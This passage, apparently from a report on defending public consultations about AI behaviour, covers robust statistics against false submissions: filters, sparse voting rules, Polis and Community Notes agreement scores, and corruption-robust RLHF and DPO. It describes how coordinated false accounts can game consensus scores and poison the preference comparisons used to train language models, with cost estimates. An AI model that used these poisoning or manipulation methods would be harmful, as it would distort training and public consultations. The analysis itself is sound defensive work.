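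5. Otherwise, compute each response's squared distance from the mean along that direction, lower the weights of the responses with large distances, and go back to step 2.

Versions differ mainly in the last step. Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2018 version deletes every response beyond a cut-off. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) describes a version that multiplies each response's weight by 1 − τ/(2ρ), where τ is the response's squared distance and ρ is at least as large as the largest τ. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a third version, which deletes responses at random and is more likely to delete those that are farther away.

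Variance is the right thing to check because a small group cannot move an average far without standing far away from it. To shift the mean by Δ, false submissions that make up a share ε must lie on average Δ/ε from the honest mean. The gap between the two groups then adds

(1 − ε)Δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. Halving ε while keeping the same shift roughly doubles the extra variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that extra variance of order Δ²/ε is unavoidable for any large shift, even if attackers see the honest responses first and replace some of them. So if the filter finds no direction with excess variance, the mean cannot have moved far, whoever the attackers are. The organiser doesn't have to identify them.

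The same arithmetic explains why the filter takes more weight from corrupted responses than from honest ones. The variance in the chosen direction is the average squared distance from the mean. Honest responses can contribute only about as much as honest variance allows, plus a little because the attack has moved the mean away from them. If the total is several times that amount, corrupted responses must account for most of it, so removing weight in proportion to squared distance removes mostly corrupted weight. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) proves this formally. Since corrupted responses start with only a share ε of the weight, the filter removes all of them before it has removed much more than ε of the honest weight.

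### What the filter guarantees

The 2018 paper proves two guarantees under different assumptions about honest responses. The stronger one requires the honest responses to have identity covariance, meaning that the answers to each question have variance 1 and answers to different questions are uncorrelated. The responses must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme positions in every direction are about as rare as under a bell curve. The error is then of order ε√log(1/ε).

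The weaker guarantee assumes only that the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction. The error is then √ε·σ, up to a constant factor. Neither this formula nor the one for the stronger guarantee contains d. With ε at 10% and σ = 1, the stronger guarantee's formula gives 0.15 and the weaker one's gives 0.32, compared with 1.0 for ε√d at 100 questions.

Both guarantees require many responses. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the stronger one requires about d/ε² responses and the weaker one about (d/ε) log d. For 100 questions and ε = 10%, that means roughly 10,000 and 4,600. For the 275 statements in Anthropic's exercise, the stronger guarantee would require about 27,500 responses at the same ε. The exercise had 1,002 participants, most of whom never saw most of the statements.

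The proofs also tend to cover only small corrupted shares. Hopkins and colleagues' main theorem covers shares only up to 10%, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* requires ε to be below 1/12, or about 8%. A variant by Hopkins and colleagues reaches the best possible breakdown point of one half, but the standard results mostly don't cover an organiser whose audit puts ε between 8% and 28%.

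Not knowing ε exactly is a smaller problem. The organiser can run the filter with several values of ε and use a statistical test to choose among the results, as Diakonikolas and colleagues show in their 2019 paper. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) found that the best methods were not very sensitive to the value used, as long as it was at least as large as the true ε. The upper end of an audit's range for ε is therefore a sensible choice.

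Both guarantees formally hold against an adaptive attacker who replaces some of the honest responses. But the filter works by finding outliers, and deleting honest responses does not create any.

### An example with 100 questions

The numbers in this example are assumed. A consultation has 100 yes/no questions, coded 1 and −1, and receives 10,000 complete responses, of which 1,000 are false. Honest opinion is evenly split on every question, and an honest person's answers to different questions are independent. The honest responses therefore have mean zero on every question and variance 1 in every direction.

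The organiser first needs to know how much variance chance alone can produce. With 100 questions there are so many possible directions that one of them will always look somewhat stretched. Anderson and Phillips use the bound

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where n is the number of responses and t sets a safety margin. They derive it for bell-shaped data, but it is a reasonable guide for votes. Without a margin it gives 1.1² = 1.21. With t = 10, the value they use, it gives 1.2² = 1.44.

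If all the attackers answer yes to every question, they shift each question's mean by 0.1, raising measured support from 50% to 55%. The mean vector moves by 1.0, ten times the typical sampling error of 0.1. In the direction that weights all questions equally, the variance becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9.9.

Now suppose the attackers are less blatant and each says yes about 65% of the time, so their average vote is 0.3. The mean vector moves by 0.3 and the top variance rises to 1.8.

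| Attackers' average vote | Shift in the mean vector | Top variance | Attackers' share of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1, or up to about 1.21 by chance | None |
| 1 (unanimous) | 1.0 | 9.9 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 46% |

Against the unanimous attack, almost any version of the filter works. Honest responses have an average squared distance of 2 from the shifted mean, and each false one has 81. If the organiser uses Hopkins and colleagues' weighting rule and sets ρ to the largest squared distance in each round, the first round halves the attackers' weight and takes about 1.2% from honest respondents. After five rounds the attackers hold less than half a percent of the weight, the honest respondents have lost 3% to 4% of theirs, and the top variance is back under 1.44. (This leaves out a step in their algorithm that caps individual weights.)

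The milder attack is harder to filter out. Its variance of 1.8 is clearly too high to be chance, but the attackers account for only 46% of the squared distances, so lowering weights in proportion to squared distance would take slightly more weight from honest people than from attackers. The weaker guarantee allows this attack, since a shift of 0.3 is about √ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a variance of 9 as the threshold for that guarantee, which here would let through a shift of about 0.95. At this size, the hidden constants can cancel nearly all of the benefit.

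The stronger guarantee relies on the shape of the distribution of honest answers as well as its variance. If honest answers are independent coin flips, only about 16 of the 9,000 honest respondents will say yes to 65 or more of the 100 questions, while over half of the attackers will. A cut-off at 65 therefore removes more than 500 false responses and about 16 honest ones. The remaining attackers shift the mean by only about 0.1, the same size as the sampling error.

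Even when the filter removes nothing, the check limits how far false submissions can have shifted the mean vector. Under these assumptions, if the top variance is at most 1.44, false submissions making up 10% of the total cannot have moved it by more than about 0.25. This limit doesn't help with any single question, because 10% of submissions could move its mean by at most 0.1 anyway.

### When opinions are correlated

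People's views on different questions about AI are usually related. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse more medical questions may well want it to refuse more legal ones too. Anthropic's exercise sorted participants into opinion groups before ranking the statements, which would have made little sense if their answers were unrelated.

In a second version of the example, the only change is that honest respondents belong to two equal camps. Members of the first say yes to each question 72% of the time, and members of the second 28%. Support for every question is still 50%, and the correlation between any two questions is only 0.19, so the population is not especially polarised. But these small correlations add up across questions, just as the attackers' small shifts did, and the honest variance along the direction that separates the camps is now 20.

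If the organiser keeps the threshold at 1.44, the filter starts removing people even when there are no attackers. It lowers the weights of the people who say yes most often and those who say no most often, who are simply the firmest members of the two camps.

Raising the threshold to allow for a variance of 20 stops this but makes the guarantee useless. The bound becomes √(0.1 × 20) = 1.4, up to constants, while the unanimous attack moves the undefended mean by only 1.0. In general, the bound √ε·σ is smaller than the undefended shift ε√d only when σ² is less than εd, which is 10 here. If a single divide runs through all the questions, this requires the average correlation between answers to be below roughly ε. Asking more questions on the same divide doesn't help, because the variance of honest answers grows with d.

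A better algorithm would not remove this limit. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) note in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that both error rates are the best possible even with unlimited computing power. Here, a tenth of the responses agreeing with everything adds about 9 to the variance, so an organiser who has already accepted that honest opinion may have a variance of 20 cannot conclude from variance alone that those responses are insincere.

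The guarantee describes the worst case, and an organiser who knows more can do better. Anderson and Phillips point out that an organiser who knows the honest covariance can rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1, run the filter, and then undo the scaling. In the two-camp example, the unanimous attack raises the variance along the dividing line from 20 to 27, a ratio of 1.35. This is above the 1.21 that chance could produce but below the cautious threshold of 1.44, so an attack that was obvious when opinions were independent is now borderline. If the false submissions instead resembled those of one camp, that camp would only appear to have grown from 50% to 55% of respondents. The top variance would not rise, but the mean vector would still move by 0.44.

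The organiser also needs to estimate the covariance of the honest responses. Doing this from the corrupted data takes on the order of d²/ε² responses, even for bell-shaped data. For 100 questions and ε = 0.1, that is a million responses. A trusted panel that answered the same questions could provide the estimate, but an organiser with such a panel might do better to report the panel's averages.

### Tests so far

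Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first experiments with the filter in 2017. They drew honest points from a bell curve with identity covariance, set ε at 10%, and varied the number of dimensions from 100 to 400. The errors of the ordinary mean and the geometric median grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost the same as that of the honest points' mean. These results showed that the method could run on a laptop and that the theory's constants were often pessimistic. The test conditions favored the filter, since the honest data met its assumptions exactly and each run had at least 100,000 points.

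The same paper includes a test of the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. The two main directions of variation in this data normally reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding false points ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it, but it also discarded the data of some real people from places with few samples, such as Turkey.

Anderson and Phillips ran much harsher tests in 2025, with at least as many dimensions as data points. In one test, with 500 points, 500 dimensions and ε at 10%, the ordinary mean had an error of 2.47 and the standard filter had an error of 13.49. The filter's threshold for the top variance, about 1.7, did not account for the noise that comes from having few points per dimension. Clean data with equal numbers of points and dimensions has a top variance of around 4, so the filter kept deleting points until hardly any remained.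 When Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with the bound used in the example above, the filter's error fell to 1.07.

Consultations are closer to this setting than to the 2017 one. Even if all 1,002 of Anthropic's participants had voted on all 275 statements, the top variance could reach about 2.3 by chance, or 3.4 with the safety margin.

The corrected filter still failed on real data. Anderson and Phillips used four language models to produce embeddings of the word "field" from sentences where it meant farmland. They then mixed in embeddings of "field" as a field of study and tried to recover the average farmland embedding. The filter did far worse than the plain mean, and it did worse even without corruption, because it requires the covariance of the honest data, which was unknown.

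A related method, quantum entropy scoring, did nearly as well as if there had been no false points. It scores each point against all the high-variance directions together instead of only the top one. It worked only with an added rule to stop once it had removed twice the expected corrupted share. The rule is easy to copy, and an organiser should probably add it to any filter, although it helped the standard one only slightly.

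Anderson and Phillips also report good results for a simpler method, median-of-means, which splits the data into ten chunks, averages each, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. This is hard to explain if the chunks are random, because each would contain about the same share of false points as the whole dataset, and the median of ten shifted averages is still shifted. The result may reflect the order in which the experiment stored its data, so relying on this result for a consultation would be risky.

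The embedding tests are somewhat relevant to free-text answers, which organisers may also convert to embeddings. But there seems to be no published test of a filter on survey answers or votes, where honest respondents commonly fall into two or more camps. The closest test, in the 2025 study, used an artificial dataset with three equal groups of honest points. Several of the best methods did noticeably worse on it, and Anderson and Phillips suspect that they sometimes removed a whole group.

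Before relying on a filter, an organiser can run a rough version of the missing test by applying the filter to answers from a trusted panel, or from an earlier consultation with little sign of corruption, and checking whom it removes. If a filter set for ε = 10% removes a fifth of a clean dataset, or removes mostly people from one camp, its assumptions do not fit the way people answered.

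## Sparse votes and scores for agreement across groups

Most people in these exercises answer only a few of the questions, so accounts that answer many of them gain influence. After moderation, the statements in Anthropic's exercise had at most 139 votes each on average, from 1,002 participants. Suppose honest participants vote on a fraction d of the statements, while attackers vote on all of them. If attackers make up a share ε of the participants, their share of the votes on each statement is

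ε/(ε + (1 − ε)d).

If d is 14%, the highest value that Anthropic's totals allow, attackers who made up 5% of participants would cast 27% of the votes on every statement, and attackers who made up 12% would cast about half. Polis, the platform that Anthropic adapted, lets participants vote on as many statements as they like, sometimes hundreds (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

An organiser can remove most of this advantage by giving everyone the same number of statements, drawn at random. That doesn't protect a statement that someone submits on the last day, or a written-in criterion that only its author rates. If only two honest people have rated a statement, three false accounts are a majority, and no rule that uses only the answers can recover the honest view.

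People also use rating scales differently. On a scale from −10 to 10, one person may give a 10 to anything they like, while another never goes above 4. These habits affect all statements equally when everyone rates everything, but when each statement has its own small set of raters, its score depends partly on how those raters use the scale.

### Putting ratings on one scale

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with an algorithm called Mehestan. In the paper's example, everyone agrees about four items, here called statements A to D, but nobody rates all four. The last row of the table assumes the two groups of raters are the same size.

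| Ratings | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view everyone shares | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 1's ratings | −3 | −2 | 0 | None |
| Group 2's ratings | None | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Group 1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | None |
| Group 2, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | None | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both groups after alignment | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem here. Group 2 never saw A, so B is the worst statement on its list and gets a 0. If group 2 is slightly larger, A and B both have a median rating of 0, although every participant prefers B. Allouah and colleagues prove that all reasonable methods that rescale each person's ratings independently fail in this way.

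Mehestan starts with the same rescaling and then compares people with one another. If two people have both rated B and C, and each gave the two statements different ratings, the ratio of their gaps counts as one person's vote on how far to stretch the other's ratings. Both groups have a gap of 0.67 between B and C, so neither group's ratings need stretching. The algorithm then compares levels. Group 2 rated B and C a third of a point lower than group 1 did, so group 1's ratings move down by a sixth of a point and group 2's move up by a sixth. The two groups now agree on B and C, and the gaps between the four statements are in the ratio 1:2:1, as in the shared view.

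Attackers could interfere with this alignment by submitting ratings that stretch or shift everyone else's. Mehestan therefore uses a clipped average to combine the votes on stretching and shifting, so values far from the centre count only up to a limit. This limit widens as more people take part.

### A cap on each account's effect

The last step combines the aligned ratings of each statement into a score. The algorithm picks the value z that minimises

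z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − x| over all ratings x.

Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score towards zero, more strongly the further the score is from zero. Each rater pulls with a fixed force and can shift the score by at most L. If n raters all give a statement the same positive rating x, its score is x or nL, whichever is smaller.

Allouah and colleagues call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each score by at most L. F false accounts can therefore move a score by at most F × L, even on a statement that no honest person has rated. The mean and the median have no such limit, since a lone rater can set the result to any value. Allouah and colleagues note that trimmed means also lack this limit.

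The cap limits how far each account can move a score, regardless of how many people take part, so it protects best against a small number of false accounts. With L at 0.1, a hundred accounts could in principle move a score by 10, but the scores in the example span less than 1.5. An organiser still needs another way to limit the number of false accounts.

The cap also makes scores less accurate. To keep an account's total effect within L, Mehestan limits its effect in each step to L/7. With L at 0.1, a statement needs 70 raters to reach a score of 1, however much they like it. If 40 people rate one statement at 0.6 and 20 rate another at 1, the scores are 0.57 and 0.29. The lower-rated statement wins because more people rated it. An organiser who uses this rule should check that the ranking does not simply follow the number of raters.

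With enough raters the distortion disappears, at least when everyone agrees. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a unanimous view, up to the choice of scale, under two conditions. Every two voters must have at least two statements in common to which each gave different ratings, and each statement must have at least

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap/smallest gap)²

ratings, where the gaps are the differences between statements in the shared view, leaving out ties. In the example the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so L = 0.1 requires 1,280 ratings per statement and L = 1 requires 128. Halving the cap doubles the number of ratings needed.

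Real consultations would rarely meet these conditions. If each participant rated 34 of 275 statements at random, about one in twenty pairs of participants would have rated fewer than two of the same statements. More importantly, people don't agree unanimously about how AI should behave. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with such a cap can always recover a view held by a majority, but not all, of active voters.

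Their tests suggest that the method can work with far fewer ratings than the formula requires. They simulated 150 voters and 300 items, with honest voters who shared one set of preferences but used different scales. Among 300 random scores, two nearly always lie very close together, so N₀ would be in the billions. Mehestan still recovered the preferences well once voters had rated enough items. When ratings were very scarce, simple rescaling followed by a median did better, because too few voters had rated the same items.

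Allouah and colleagues then added attackers who rated every item, while honest voters rated about 8% of them. Mehestan stayed more accurate with L at 0.1 than with no cap, and the cap reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers. But the attackers all submitted the same random ratings, which is a fairly mild attack, and the honest voters never disagreed.

### How Solidago combines the parts

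Tournesol is a website where people compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the six-step system that has produced Tournesol's scores since September 2023. By the time the paper was written, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, so each video appeared in about 11 comparisons on average.

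Solidago first gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1. Users who confirm an email address from a domain where mass registration is hard, such as who.int, start with full trust. Others gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. Under Tournesol's settings, a user's vouches can create a total of at most four times that user's own trust.

The second step turns trust into voting rights. Accounts without trust still get a vote, but their combined voting power on a video cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated it. If the raters' trust adds up to 30, the untrusted accounts together have at most 5 votes, however many there are. This cap limits the influence someone can gain by adding accounts, which Mehestan does not do. On a video that no trusted user has rated, untrusted accounts share at most 2 votes and can move the combined score by at most 0.2 in the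 aggregation step, because Tournesol sets L to 0.1.

Relying on a list of trusted email domains is a drawback for a consultation because the list helps determine whose views count. A government that wanted to know what all adults think could not give extra weight to those with an institutional address, though doing so may be acceptable for recommending videos.

Solidago then turns each user's comparisons into scores and uses an adapted version of Mehestan to align them. To save computing time and cope with inactive users, it aligns everyone's scores to those of the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods that use a reference set usually don't cap each voter's effect, because a change in the set can shift many scores at once. The cap may therefore not hold for Solidago as a whole, even though Hoang and colleagues prove it for the step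 that combines the scores.

That step uses a capped version of the 20th percentile instead of the median. With enough raters, a video's score is roughly the level that four fifths of the raters' scores exceed, so a video that half the raters love and half hate gets a low score. The sixth step only converts the scores to a scale from −100 to 100 for display.

Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users and found the same trade-off as before. A looser cap gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, and a tighter one was more resilient. The simulation assumed that every user who started with full trust was honest. Nobody can run the same test on the live site, because the correct score of a video is unknown.

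### Polis's agreement score

A low percentile rewards broad approval, regardless of who usually disagrees with whom. A cross-group agreement score is high only when people who usually disagree both support a statement. Small and colleagues give Polis's version as a product over opinion groups:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agree votes)/(2 + all votes).

Each factor estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimates for small groups towards one half, which is also the estimate for a group with no votes on the statement.

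Polis works out the groups from the votes. It drops participants who have voted on fewer than seven statements and fills each remaining blank with the statement's average vote. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where those who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. When 86% of the vote table is blank, most of the values used to make the map are these averages.

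Suppose there are two groups, and 80% of one and 75% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If attackers create a third group with an estimated agreement of 5%, the score falls to 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Eighteen accounts that all vote "disagree" are enough to produce that estimate, since (1 + 0)/(2 + 18) = 0.05. The formula does not weight groups by size, so these eighteen accounts have as much influence on the score as a group of several hundred people.

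This attack works only if the clustering step puts the false accounts in a group of their own. In an existing group, they do much less damage. Say the group at 75% had cast 50 votes on the statement, 38 of them in agreement. Adding 18 "disagree" votes lowers its estimate to 39/70, or 56%, and the score to 0.45.

The sensitivity to small groups is intentional. *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains that even one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high. It also says that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Statements are easier to block than to promote because a high score requires support in every group.

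A new group can change the results even if it has no strong views. If it has not voted on a statement, its factor is one half, so a score of 0.60 would drop to 0.30. Adding a group also makes a fixed threshold stricter. With the two groups in Anthropic's exercise, the cutoff of 0.723 required about 85% agreement in each, but with three it would have required about 90%. Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the cutoff.

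Organisers can check for this by publishing the number and size of the groups and recalculating the scores with each group left out in turn. If a statement's score rises from 0.03 to 0.60 when one group of eighteen accounts is left out, the organisers should look at those accounts before dropping the statement.

### Using many divisions instead of one

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to any score that relies on a single division into groups, including the one that Remesh, another deliberation platform, uses. A Remesh score is the lowest approval rate in any group, and organisers typically name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. The false group in the example above would lower a Remesh score from 75% to 5%, but it could not form if the organiser had already fixed the groups and checked who belonged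 to each.

Blair and colleagues propose using every other statement to divide the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. One of their scores, pairwise disagreement, gives each division the value

4 × w × a₁ × (1 − w) × a₂,

where w is the share of participants on one side, and a₁ and a₂ are the approval rates of the statement on the two sides. The final score is the average over all divisions. It is proportional to the total disagreement between pairs of people who approve of the statement, so it is high when many pairs of supporters agree on this and little else.

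Because the formula includes the size of each side, small groups lose their veto. A division that separates 2% of participants from the rest can contribute at most 4 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.08, compared with 1 for an even division. Eighteen accounts among a thousand participants would hardly affect the result, whether they were false or belonged to real people with a serious objection. The average also gives every statement equal weight, so ten copies of one statement would count ten times. An organiser who lets participants add statements would have to remove duplicates first.

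Blair and colleagues tested their scores on approval votes from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, with more than 2,500 voters each, and on a Polis discussion about Seattle's minimum wage. When votes were missing, their scores were considerably more stable than Polis's. The tests did not include false accounts.

### Community Notes

X, the social network, uses an agreement score to decide which user-written notes to display under misleading posts. Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at the core of the system, which predicts each rating as

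μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

μ is the overall average, and iᵤ is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The user's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ are single numbers that usually correspond to political orientation. The model estimates all of these from the ratings. The note's score is iₙ, which generally must be above 0.40 for the note to appear in public.

For each note, this amounts to drawing a line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. If only one side likes the note, the line slopes, and its slope, fₙ, accounts for the support. If both sides like it, the line is high throughout, including at viewpoint zero, where its height is iₙ.

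Selvam and colleagues examined whether a coordinated group could fake support from both sides. They used X's public data from January 2021 to January 2025, with 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint, and the model assigned them viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the threshold.

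| Notes with a score below | Could pass with fewer than 10 ratings, viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Same, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Up to 10.7% of notes in the lower half could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings if the accounts adding them had viewpoints as extreme as those of some real users. The simulated accounts reached only a narrower range of viewpoints, for which the figure is 7.0%. Notes that most raters disliked were safe, and those closer to the threshold were much easier to push over it.

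The analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, even when no accounts are false. This can happen when the existing raters are close together on one side and like the note, and someone further out on the same side rejects it. The new rating tilts the line, which raises its value at viewpoint zero. Anyone who adapts this model for a consultation should test whether votes against a statement can raise its score.

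Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, with ten phone numbers at $3 each for a month and ten ratings at five cents of labour each. This leaves out the ratings that establish the accounts' viewpoints, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account. X also requires accounts to be six months old, so the phone numbers would cost $180 if they had to stay active throughout. An organised campaign could easily afford even the higher total of about $230.

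These figures apply only to the core model and ignore the extra ratings that a note attracts once it is public, which can bring a bad note down again. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. According to the study, the last rule adds little, since the attack already produces support from both sides. The similarity check is better suited to the attack, but it becomes more effective as accounts rate more notes together, so it would have much less data in a consultation that runs once. X has since added a check based on ratings that it requests from users.

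Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the first author is a former intern on the team. They had an interest in presenting the system as well defended, but they also published a weakness in it, and the data and code are public.

Polis, Community Notes, and Blair and colleagues' scores share the weakness of inferring people's viewpoints from votes that the account holders choose. An account that votes with one camp on twenty statements counts as a member of that camp on the twenty-first, whoever controls it. A group can therefore build voting records on both sides and use them to fake agreement, or build a separate record to fake a dissenting minority.

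An organiser can avoid this by defining the groups with facts checked at recruitment, such as age or region, but the real disagreements may not match those groups. The organiser can also find the opinion groups using only the votes of a trusted panel. Other participants could still join one of these groups by voting as its members do, but they could not create a new one.

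## Using contributed preferences to train a model

Once each statement has a score, developers still have to use the scores to change how a model behaves. Many developers skip the statements, ask people to choose between pairs of answers, and train a model on the choices, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to behaviour

In the first step of RLHF, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer A a number r(A). The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

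P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal rewards, people are equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is 0.85 higher, 70% choose A. The developer picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

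The reward model is an estimator, and for one pair of answers it reproduces the vote. If 52% of honest people prefer A and a tenth of all comparisons are false votes for B, A's share drops to 46.8% and its reward falls below B's. With many prompts, the reward model scores answers by features they share, so false choices about medical warnings on twenty prompts can change how it scores warnings on all the others.

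An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this kind of training amounts to a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, even when the designers never chose one. The Borda count gives each answer a point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose six people rank four answers A, B, C, D and four people rank them B, A, C, D. A gets 26 points and B gets 24. If two of B's supporters move A to last place, A falls to 22 and B wins, even though six of the ten prefer A.

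Everyone in that example is a real participant who misreports, which is a different threat from false submissions. Researchers studying corruption assume that a limited share of the comparisons may be false in any way, while those studying strategic behaviour examine whether a participant can get a better model by lying.

### When a share of the comparisons is false

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who sees all the data and then alters a share ε of the comparisons, including the answers being compared. Because ε is a share of comparisons, not of people, it rises when false accounts answer more prompts than real people do, as with sparse votes.

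The method first runs a filter on the features of the answers, much like the one for survey responses. It then uses trimmed likelihood to fit a reward model. It fits the model to all the remaining comparisons, drops the share ε that the model fits worst, refits, and repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving. In harder cases, it keeps a set of plausible rewards and chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across that set.

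The damage the attack can do depends on which answers people compared. If no honest participant compared answers that differ in politeness, a few false comparisons can determine the reward for politeness.

| What the comparisons must cover | Loss grows with | At ε = 1% | At ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which answers can differ | Roughly ε | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Only the directions that matter for the best model | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.56 |
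| The same, plus good coverage of the best model's average features | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |

These figures leave out large factors that grow with the number of features, d. The first guarantee requires a coverage constant of at least 5ε. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so for single answers that constant cannot exceed 4/d. This means ε can be at most 0.8/d, or 0.8% with 100 features. The third guarantee includes a factor of d^(3/2). With 100 features, ε at 10% and the other constants set to 1, the bound on the loss is about 316, but the worst possible model could lose only 20. The theorems therefore show how the loss scales with ε, but their guarantees are too weak to be useful for a consultation of ordinary size.

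Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and describe a test on language models as interesting but challenging.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every comparison but limits its effect. The method adds a correction δ to each reward gap and penalises its size, so most corrections stay at zero. When the model gives a recorded choice a very low probability, δ accounts for part of the mismatch, which limits the comparison's influence on the rewards to λ, the weight of the penalty. Without the correction, that influence would be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the choice. If λ is 0.3, a choice with a probability of 10% has an influence of 0.3 instead of 0.9.

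The cap helps only if a choice conflicts with other comparisons. It cannot change which answer wins when a single pair is judged on its own.

Their theorem bounds the average squared error in the reward gaps. The bound shrinks to zero only if the number of false comparisons grows more slowly than the total, so it does not shrink to zero when an attacker maintains a fixed share. If that share is 10%, the bound allows a typical error of 5 in a reward gap even with the most favourable constants, which is the difference between an even split and 99% agreement. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that every correction δ is zero, which reduces the method to the ordinary fit. Support for the method therefore has to come from its experiments.

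The experiment most like an attack used simulated robots. The researchers generated comparisons from a known reward, then reversed the preferences in those with the clearest right answer. A score of 1 means the trained model performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Robot | Method | 6% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
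| HalfCheetah | With corrections | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | With corrections | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | With corrections | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The corrections helped in eight of nine cases, though scores varied a lot between runs. At 25%, both methods had mostly failed.

The team also trained Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, on public datasets of human preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those the model gave before preference training. The corrected version of DPO won 64% of comparisons on dialogue and 62% on summaries, while ordinary DPO won 60% and 58%. With 800 prompts per task, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so these gains are suggestive at best. The corrected version also beat ordinary DPO after the researchers flipped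 labels at random, but random flips mostly cancel out, unlike those from a coordinated campaign.

Both teams assume that all honest choices reflect one true reward. That is reasonable for a robot being trained to run forwards, but in a consultation on values, a choice that is unlikely under the model may reflect honest disagreement. The corrections flagged 10.8% of the summary comparisons and 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons, although neither set was known to have been attacked.

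Later work extends these methods without removing the main limits. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study systems that keep learning as feedback arrives. Their bound separates the loss that ordinary learning incurs from a penalty proportional to the total corruption. If attackers corrupt a fixed share of the feedback, the penalty per round never shrinks. In tests with four kinds of attack, giving less weight to uncertain comparisons reduced the accumulated loss.

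*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) combines a filter with trimmed likelihood for several interacting systems, and *RoDiF* (2026) ignores a set share of the labels when training a robot. Like Mandal and colleagues' method, both need a value for ε. In a consultation, that value would have to come from an audit. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also address flipped preferences.

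### How one participant can capture the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models participants who want different things. Each of k participants has a personal weight for every feature of an answer, and an answer's value to them is the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the model with the highest average value, or welfare. One existing method estimates each participant's weights from their comparisons of answers and adds up the estimates.

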